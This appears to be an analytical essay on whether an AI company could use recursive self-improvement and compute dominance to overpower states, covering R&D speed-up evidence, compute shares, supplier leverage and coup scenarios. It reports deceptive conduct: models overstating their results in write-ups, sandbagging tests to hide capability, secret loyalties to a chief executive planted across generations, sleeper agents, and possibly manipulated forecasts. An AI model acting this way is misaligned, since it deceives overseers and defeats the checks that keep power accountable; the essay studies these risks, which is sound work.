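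METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

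Outsiders can check very little of this. The material Anthropic removed includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are almost exactly the numbers the growth model needs. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

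METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but less than twofold. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

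### From faster models back to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten. Her reasoning starts from the fact that capability comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Compute hasn't been growing any faster, so algorithmic progress might have to go two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But algorithmic progress itself needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to account for the easy ideas that Anthropic has already used up.

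A tenfold speed-up of this kind means a researcher does ten days of work in one, which is a lot more than having ten assistants. It differs from the tenfold speed-up in the three-month example, which applied to overall progress. By Cotra's arithmetic, researchers would have to work at least a hundred times faster to raise the pace of progress from double to tenfold. If experiments and thinking were strong complements, no speed-up of the researchers would be enough to reach that pace.

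Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to what Anthropic's staff report informally, which is about twelvefold with the company's internal models. But people are bad at judging this, and the earlier claim of a fourfold gain had already met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted that claim to mean that AI would help the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, and considered this very unlikely.

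Code output gives another estimate of how much coding agents speed up researchers. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to the figure, and in all of them coding agents more than doubled researchers' speed. That result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

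Even so, few people predicted an acceleration this large. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right about the cause, its result is also evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which puts σ close to zero. If σ were that low, speeding up the researchers would have achieved very little unless Anthropic had also found a lot more compute for experiments.

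### Results from elsewhere

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had been rising steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, or something may have changed since October. If the October report was right and Anthropic has doubled its pace, at least one large rival was still progressing at the old pace, like the rival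 in the three-month example.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while one separate coding agent did the programming throughout. Compared with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts, the model got 2.3 times as much out of its experimental compute. That efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If it carries over to real projects, it would ease the compute bottleneck, because a company whose AI picks better experiments needs fewer of them.

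In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and their scores are hard to interpret because they already knew of the method.

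The two results are fairly consistent. Models are now very good at using a fixed budget to work on a question that someone has already framed, and much worse at coming up with a method themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own benchmarks are running out of questions that its best models get wrong.

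The evidence supports roughly the twofold case at one company, with a wide margin of error, and nothing close to the tenfold case. A twofold speedup would turn a lead of 3.5 points into 7, which satisfies the first premise in a weak form, but a rival could still catch up.

### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks that AI will help with AI research without setting off runaway self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert says the idea of a runaway loop rests on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each generation improves by more than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to make all three fail. In Lambert's view, adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste, and progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

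One thing that slows self-improvement is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's test loss or raise its score on a single benchmark by trying thousands of small changes. But the best human researchers combine many different ideas in one model without letting any of them spoil the others. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

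Cunningham and colleagues formalize this worry. Suppose that training has two parts, each of which takes half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while, in what they call a growth spurt, and then stall until AI could improve the other part too. Some spurts would end because software can't exceed a chip's capacity. If it already uses half of that capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

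Patel answers that AI research is much easier to check than Lambert's argument implies. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants a recipe that works, and it can test one by running it. Improvements found on one narrow task also often help with many others. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing the right measure is most of the work, because a system that pursues a bad one will learn to cheat.

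Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress has come from better training data, which might be hard to automate. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than architecture did. But most of the gain from data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields. AI that could do their job could presumably do this work too. The study covered only pretraining, and expert knowledge may matter more for the tasks and environments that companies build for reinforcement learning.

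Lambert was writing in March 2026, and METR's findings in November count against the view that AI makes no difference to the pace. They don't refute Lambert, because a one-time doubling of speed followed by linear progress would also produce them. The growth model allows for both views, since friction corresponds to a high β or a low σ. Friction limits how large the lead becomes, but Lambert doesn't expect it to keep the field open to many competitors. The same essay describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

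### Building on the leader's model

A company that is behind might be able to skip most of the work the leader did. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, then sells access to GPT-8. A competitor can use GPT-8 to help build its own next model without first developing its own equivalents of GPT-6 and GPT-7. If AI is what speeds up a company's research, selling access to that AI also speeds up its customers' research, including that of competitors trying to catch up.

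To stop rivals from using its AI to catch up, the leader could keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one. It could also sell models that are good at only a few things, or limit how much each customer can use them, since large-scale AI research takes a huge number of queries. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't copy it, and has accused DeepSeek of training models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

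How much this protects the leader depends on how long it waits before releasing its research model. If the company in the earlier example, with a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, releases the model on the first day and the rival can use it equally well, both speed up together and the gap stays at 3.5 points. If the company waits a month, it makes ten months of progress at the old pace while the rival makes one. The gap grows to twelve months, or 14 points, and stays there once both run at the new speed. If the company never releases the model, the gap reaches 35 points before the rival has built its own. Anthropic published the results of one internal model about four months after building it, so a delay of this length would not be unusual.

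A company that holds back its best model gives up some of the revenue that would have paid for more chips, and it risks losing customers to a rival that releases its own. These losses matter less the faster research goes, because each month of secrecy yields more progress. A leader that expected a tenfold speed-up would have a strong reason to keep the model internal, but one that expected a twofold speed-up would gain only a few index points by doing so and might well prefer the revenue.

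Secrecy doesn't protect a lead if someone steals the model or employees take the methods elsewhere, although a rival short of chips could still fall behind again.

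## Whether one company could hold most of the computing power

The argument's second premise is that the leader will have so much more compute than its rivals that they cannot keep up. But whether a company is far ahead can depend on how compute is measured.

### Three measures of dominance

The simplest measure is a company's share of the world's AI compute. Suppose one company has 40%, three rivals have 15% each, and small users have the rest. The leader has about 2.7 times as much as any one rival, so a rival working alone would struggle to keep up. But the three rivals together have 45%, more than the leader.

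Whether 40% amounts to dominance therefore depends on whether the rivals can work together. They would have to show their unreleased models and methods to direct competitors, and competition law might stop them. Each would also be tempted to drop out and rent its chips to the leader, which can probably pay the most. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, already rents compute to xAI's rivals Anthropic and Google.

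The share of world compute and the ratio to the next company both leave out how the companies use their chips. An AI company needs chips to serve its customers and to do research. If the leader in the example uses 70% of its chips for customers, it has 12% of the world's compute left for research. A rival with few customers might use only 10% of its chips for them, which would leave it with 13.5%. The rival would be slightly ahead in research compute, the kind that matters most for self-improvement.

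None of these measures showed a dominant company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
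| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.1 times as much computing power as Google DeepMind, but the ranges of the estimates overlap so much that it may not have been ahead at all. The other four frontier labs combined had 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI also used about half of its computing power to serve customers that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world total and that all five labs together probably had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and image generators.

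### How revenue buys more compute

A company with a better model can charge more for it, rent more chips with the money and use them to build the next model. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells analysis of the chip and data-centre industries, gave figures for this loop in August 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

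He measures compute by the electricity it draws. Renting a megawatt of chips usually costs $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt. Suppose two companies each use a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) to serve customers and pay $12 million a year per megawatt. They differ only in how much customers will pay for their models, so one earns $50 million per megawatt and the other $20 million. After paying for its gigawatt, the first has $38 billion left and the second $8 billion. If they spent all of it on more compute at the same price, the first could rent another 3.2 gigawatts and the second about 0.7.

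The supply of chips grows slowly, so the leader's purchases also leave less for everyone else. Dylan Patel thinks manufacturers further down the supply chain, such as the German firm that makes mirrors for chip-making machines, take years to respond to a surge in demand.

Anthropic's accounts fit his figures well. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, but the $5.6 billion includes research. Dylan Patel estimates that AI labs have been using about 40% of their compute to serve customers. If that was true of Anthropic, it earned about $5.20 for every dollar it spent on compute for customers, close to the ratio of fifty to ten.

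The loop is new and has already weakened. In 2025, Anthropic's compute cost 160% of its revenue, so investors were paying for the growth. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute bill rose 77%, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose only 47%, to $17.0 billion. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of the bill was for short-term compute, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

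When compute is scarce, its owners can take part of the leading AI company's earnings by charging more. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has rented out chips for $25–40 million per megawatt. At $40 million, a company that earns $50 million per megawatt keeps $10 million.

The loop can also run backwards. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must keep paying for its compute, but its customers can leave at any time. If a rival released a better model, Anthropic could lose revenue and still have to pay for the compute. It would also lose revenue if it kept its best model private.

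A company with enough savings could go without customers for a while. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and owed about $70 billion under its commitments for the year from October 2026. If those commitments stayed the same and it had no other costs, it could pay them for nearly two years without any customers. If it currently uses 60% of its compute for research and training, turning away every customer would increase the compute for that work by two-thirds almost immediately. No competitor could build data centres that quickly. But winning the customers back would be hard, so the company would probably turn them away only if it expected to benefit from self-improvement soon.

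### The forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028. He says they are taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026, and he expects them to take 40–50% in 2027. Each began 2026 with about two gigawatts or slightly less and should finish it with more than five.

These figures alone don't give the two companies a majority. They started with much less than half of the world's compute, so they can't end up with more than half unless they take more than half of what is added. The forecast therefore requires them to take well over half of the compute the world adds in 2028.

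By the podcast's numbers, the companies had just under 4 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If they took 30% of the 30 gigawatts that the world adds in 2026 and 45% of the 50 gigawatts added in 2027, they would have about 35. If they then took half of the 70 gigawatts expected in 2028, they would have about 70 out of a world total of roughly 200, or 35%. If they took three-quarters, they would have 44%. Their share of computing would be higher than their share of gigawatts, because a larger part of their fleet would be new and new chips do several times as much work per watt. A majority of computing is possible on these numbers, but it depends heavily on how much of the new capacity they take in 2028.

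Dylan Patel gave reasons to doubt that the two companies could take that much computing power. They might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell. He also thought regulators could stop the two companies from releasing their best models, which would leave them with less money to bid.

Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In what it calls a naive illustration, the companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. At those rates, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years, pass half in 2029, and reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI says the trend might not last, because once the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, which already spends almost 1% of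 gross world product a year on chips and data centres.

Anthropic has signed contracts on the scale the forecast requires. Published totals for its future commitments range from $542 billion to about $895 billion. They differ partly because its filings describe several overlapping kinds of commitment, as *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains. But about $214 billion of the largest total consists of deals that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or getting permits. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* also warns that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power and permits.

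Dylan Patel sells research about this industry, so he has a commercial interest in people thinking it is important. But his forecast is only somewhat more aggressive than Epoch AI's illustration, and it seems plausible that the two companies will together hold most of the computing power around the end of the decade if spending keeps growing.

But the forecast describes two companies, and the second premise requires a single company to hold most of the computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic split 60% of the world's compute evenly, neither has a computing advantage over the other. The two have also been getting more equal. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and, by its own estimate, Anthropic had 1.4. Both should have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026.

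The revenue loop might eventually put one of the two leading companies ahead, because the one with the better model could outbid the other for chips. It would probably have to keep the better model for years. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in early 2026, but its growth slowed in the third quarter, when, in Mowshowitz's view, it struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Dylan Patel considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible contenders for third place, because they are building a lot of computing power before they have customers for it.

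### What rivals can do with less compute

Companies with far more compute have not yet pulled far ahead of their rivals. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts of compute each. Anthropic should have at least 25 times as much by the end of 2026, yet Moonshot's best open model trails the best closed models by about three months.

Smaller labs can stay close to the leader partly because a final training run uses only a small part of a big company's chips. According to Dylan Patel, pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, at a time when the company had several gigawatts. The company used most of the rest to test ideas. A lab with 200 megawatts can therefore match the leader's training runs but not its research experiments. For now, it can avoid many of those experiments by learning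 from published work and from the models the leader releases.

The same distinction helps in judging Howard's 2023 claim that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train. Pre-training Mythos cost at most $330–500 million, the price of 200 megawatts for two months at $10–15 million per megawatt a year. Most of the year's other Claude models were probably much cheaper, since McCandlish said each took fewer than 10^26 operations. Running 10^26 operations costs about $70 million if H100 chips run at 40% of their top 8-bit speed and cost $2 an hour. The price of a single run is therefore still close to Howard's figure, and thousands of companies could pay it.

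A company that spent Howard's $100 million could train a good model if somebody else had already worked out how, but it couldn't pay for its own research programme on anything like the leader's scale. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $107 million a day, including the cost of serving customers.

Howard also suggested that volunteers could train models together over the internet. He wrote that in 2023 the world had more compute in gaming machines than in AI, and that people already donated their computers' spare time to science through projects such as Folding@home. Since then, OpenAI alone has increased its compute about 17-fold in two years. If a typical gaming card does a tenth of the work of an H100, matching OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would take 17 million cards running day and night, and matching all the AI chips sold by then would take about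 200 million.

Volunteers would also be slowed down by their internet connections, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and home connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. They might still train a smaller model, but they could not keep up with a leader running thousands of experiments to improve its next one.

Howard's broader claim, that it's hard to keep people away from a powerful model, has held up better. Dylan Patel points out that anyone can rent a rack of chips, download the weights of a Kimi model and sell access to it for more than the chips cost. Many people can therefore run a model that is only months old, but this doesn't give them enough compute to develop its successor. Howard's remedy of publishing models would spread today's AI more widely without ending a dominant company's compute advantage.

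### Who could cut the leader off

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Another Epoch AI analysis found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of these five build models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first and might learn about its strategy from the compute it orders.

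If the leader rents servers from a cloud company, that company could switch them off within hours. The cloud company would break its contract and lose a huge amount of revenue, but the leader couldn't physically stop it. The leader would still have its weights if it had stored copies elsewhere, but it would need other chips to run them.

SpaceX will soon be able to take back the chips it supplies to Anthropic without breaking any contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements under which Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, expected in December 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take back the chips under one agreement by early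 April and the rest by the end of May. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily redeploy them to other customers or use them for its own models.

Chip suppliers have less power over a leader in the short run, because the chips it already has would keep working. Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But many of these chips depend on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, on three big memory makers, and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If a leader with 40% of the world's compute could get no new chips and its three rivals each tripled their compute every year, each rival would overtake it in about eleven months. A cutoff could take longer to have an effect, because Anthropic arranges its compute 12–18 months before it can use it and some deliveries might already be on their way.

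Electricity and permits mostly limit how much new computing power a company can add. Dylan Patel mentions a ban on new data centres in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. Such rules would slow the leader over several years, but they would also slow any rival building in the same place. Losing electricity at an existing site would stop the work there immediately, though a company with many sites could move some of it elsewhere.

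The suppliers have strong financial reasons not to cut the leader off. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, and that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. SpaceX got about a third of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Each supplier gains by renting to the leader, even if all of them would be worse off under the leader's control. A supplier is most likely to cut the leader off if it becomes a serious competitor or comes to fear the leader more than it values the revenue.

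Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its suppliers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and puts them in data centres that other companies operate for it. Forlini reports that it has agreed to pay $125 billion in rent over five years. This gives it dedicated machines that a cloud company can't reassign to its own researchers, but its partners still provide the land, buildings and power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment, about a twentieth of what it spent on compute. A leading AI company that wanted to be safe from its suppliers would have to own data centres and power plants, and would still need to buy the next generation of chips from someone else.

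## Whether the leading company could overpower a state

A company with the best AI and most of the chips would have beaten its competitors, but it would still have to obey court orders and would probably still rent its computers from firms that could switch them off. The argument's third premise is that the company's lead would eventually give it power over states.

### Market dominance, influence and decisive advantage

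A company can dominate a market without being able to overpower a state. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market in the first quarter of 2026, and that TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Yet the American government has repeatedly barred Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

A rich company can move closer to power over the state by paying lobbyists and funding campaigns until officials usually do what it wants. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer interviewed by Wiblin, worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. But an influential company still needs officials to agree with it, and voters can replace those officials.

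A company with a decisive strategic advantage has a large enough lead to overpower all its opponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stead and Hobbs describe it as military and intelligence capabilities good enough to neutralise an adversary's deterrent and defences.

A company might overpower its home government and still face another country's nuclear weapons. But it would then also have its home country's armed forces, and Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the country that leads in AI could ultimately give the plotters control of the rest of the world. Rose Hadshar is more cautious in her problem profile for 80,000 Hours, where she warns that the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions might be long.

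The argument about instability applies even if the company could overpower only its home government, because it would then have escaped the party best placed to restrain it.

### Cotra's two routes

Cotra starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police officers need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and police forces against drones that can hunt down anyone. Armies would need it against other armies' AI.

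As long as several companies sell equally good AI, a government can choose between them and use one company's model to check another's. If one company pulls far ahead, only its own AI may be good enough to defend against its AI. Cotra writes that people might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. If that supplier had trained its AI to obey the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, AI systems throughout the government would appear to serve it while secretly following the chief executive's orders.

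The company could also gain power without selling anything to the government. It could keep its best AI to itself and use a vast AI workforce to develop weapons until it could threaten the American military. Cotra calls this plausible and says it depends on how quickly AI improves.

Each route has a weak point. A government becomes dangerously dependent only if it lets the AI control things that matter, such as weapons or the orders that soldiers receive. It might also manage with a weaker model from another company, because some protections don't require better AI, such as disconnecting a system from the internet or having people confirm orders by hand. Cotra assumes that a big enough gap in capability would overcome such protections, but nobody has been able to test that assumption. With a private weapons programme, the company wouldn't need to find a customer, but it would lose the revenue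 from its best model and would have to hide the work from the government and many of its own staff.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues analysed coups in a 2025 report for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and they expect it to be plentiful. They calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could run one to ten billion human-level copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. They identify three ways such AI would make coups more likely.

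AI workers could be loyal to the leaders of the institution they work for. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also want it to have ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which might include an instruction to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

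Another risk is a hidden loyalty, where a model seems to serve its user but really serves someone else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. If a company's research AI were secretly loyal to the chief executive, it could build the same loyalty into each new generation of models, including one that an army later bought. The army would test that model, but the company might have planted the loyalty several generations earlier. If the company was far ahead, its own AI might also be the only one good enough to run the tests.

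The last risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. Companies may never sell the models that are best at designing weapons or hacking, and may stop ordinary employees from using them. But employees would find it hard to refuse a chief executive who demanded access. A model loyal to the chief executive could also deliberately do badly in tests, so outsiders would not know how capable it was.

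Someone with these advantages would not need to defeat a whole army to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the armed forces had replaced many soldiers with robots, the plotters might also be able to hack the robots. If a single company's AI had designed most of them, many could share the same flaws, and an attacker who found a few of those flaws could disable or capture a large part of the force.

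The history of coups suggests that a general would have a better chance of seizing power than a chief executive. Soldiers stay in their barracks during a coup partly because they think the plotters have won and will be able to govern, and they usually know the plotters as fellow officers. They would have less reason to stand aside for a software company. Seizing power with military robots would also require armies to have replaced soldiers with robots on a large scale, which no army has done yet.

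### Employees as a check on their employer

Large projects require the cooperation of many people. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run its business. A chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government would need engineers to build the weapons and accountants to hide the cost, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist.

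Suppose each person who knows about a company's plan to overpower a state has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is over 99%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 5%, even if the AI is no cleverer than the people it replaced.

Replacing staff with AI also removes disagreement. Among a thousand employees, somebody will usually object to an order that the others accept. A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so if one copy would help with a coup, the rest probably would too. If the company had trained the model to refuse illegal orders and report them, the copies might be a stricter check than people. But the leaders whom this check is meant to restrain also control the training.

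A leader with loyal AI could eventually do without allies. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed the support of generals and senior officials, and that company heads have needed boards and senior executives. These people can remove a leader who goes too far. If AI did their jobs, a rebellion from inside would be harder to start, and anyone who helped with a coup could lose their job soon afterwards.

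Employees are still a strong check on the leading companies because people still direct the research. But recursive self-improvement would remove much of that check just as the company that achieved it began to extend its lead.

### Power without a coup

A company might never need to use force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a United States in which AI does almost all the work and most people live on payments from the state. Elections continue, and political parties use AI to help choose their candidates. Because technology companies supply that AI, it favours candidates who approve of those companies. Voters choose whoever offers the most generous payments, and they are fairly content because they are getting richer. A small group of rich people decides foreign policy and investment. As the interviewer, Qureshi, summarises Hadshar's view, laws, elections and the threat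 of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect.

These checks would weaken because the government would no longer need its citizens' work. Today, a government that abuses its people risks strikes and lower tax revenue, but it would risk neither if AI companies paid nearly all the taxes. Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that depend on oil or diamond revenue to neglect or exploit their people. By her rough figures, Norway, a healthy democracy, gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, while the Gulf states and Equatorial Guinea, which are not healthy democracies, get about 70% and 90%.

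Norway may have escaped the resource curse because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. If so, other democracies might cope with AI equally well. But Hadshar worries that Norway escaped because it never depended on oil as heavily as other oil-rich countries did. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. If Hadshar's is, democracies are in trouble, because she expects AI to eventually provide nearly all government revenue.

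That point is a long way off. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. If the American government taxed away all of it, that would be less than 1.5% of federal revenue, which is about $5 trillion a year.

Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote even though they aren't economically productive, which suggests that societies value political rights for their own sake. Hadshar agreed that values matter but doubted that they would be enough, because most of the world doesn't live in a democracy and AI could change people's beliefs quickly. Pensioners support Qureshi's argument, since politicians in many rich countries are afraid of losing their votes. But those countries still depend on other people's work, so the example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need anyone to work.

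A fictional scenario in Hadshar's problem profile shows how officials could become unable to restrain the leading company. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and a government council directs American AI development using systems built by a company called Apex. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. The president still has the legal power to stop the merger, but can't independently check whether the forecast was manipulated.

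This also undermines the fourth premise, because others can't intervene against a danger they don't notice. But it would probably take years, and rival companies' models would have to fail to detect the problem, or officials would have to ignore what those models detected. Hadshar also accepts that workers might gain bargaining power before they lose it. If AI automated office jobs long before manual ones, manual workers would become more valuable for a while, and voters could use that time to strengthen their institutions.

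### Factories, force and slow institutions

An AI company that designed an excellent weapon would still have to build it. That takes materials, machines, tests and a lot of time, and a government would probably notice. Anthropic, for example, rents nearly all of its computers and would struggle to equip an army.

Davidson and colleagues think that robots could eventually remove this obstacle. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. In their scenario, a company openly builds a huge, legal business with its own factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack military and political leaders. Because the factories made ordinary goods until then, there is no secret arms programme to discover.

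However, nobody could overlook an industrial empire of that size, and the government could regulate it as it grew. The robots aren't close to ready either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI by 2027 to be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027, so he would presumably expect full automation much sooner than Erdil does.

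Hacking doesn't require a factory, but it gives an attacker control only over things that computers already run. The more armies and other institutions have automated, the more power a company could therefore gain by hacking.

The state also has a large advantage today. It can arrest a company's executives and send soldiers to its data centres, and the company has only security guards and lawyers to resist with. Officials are willing to confront AI companies, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed. But they would have to decide to use force, and a company with excellent strategic advice would avoid giving them a clear reason to and would try to make itself useful to those who might act. The government would have the least evidence of danger early on, when its advantage was greatest, and by the time the danger was obvious it might need the company's AI for its own defence.

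In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will make it change society more slowly than stories of sudden takeover assume. In medicine, for instance, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a similar argument, comparing AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species. Armies also change slowly, because they have long procurement processes and established suppliers who don't want to lose their contracts, so it might take many years for an army to become dependent on a single company's AI.

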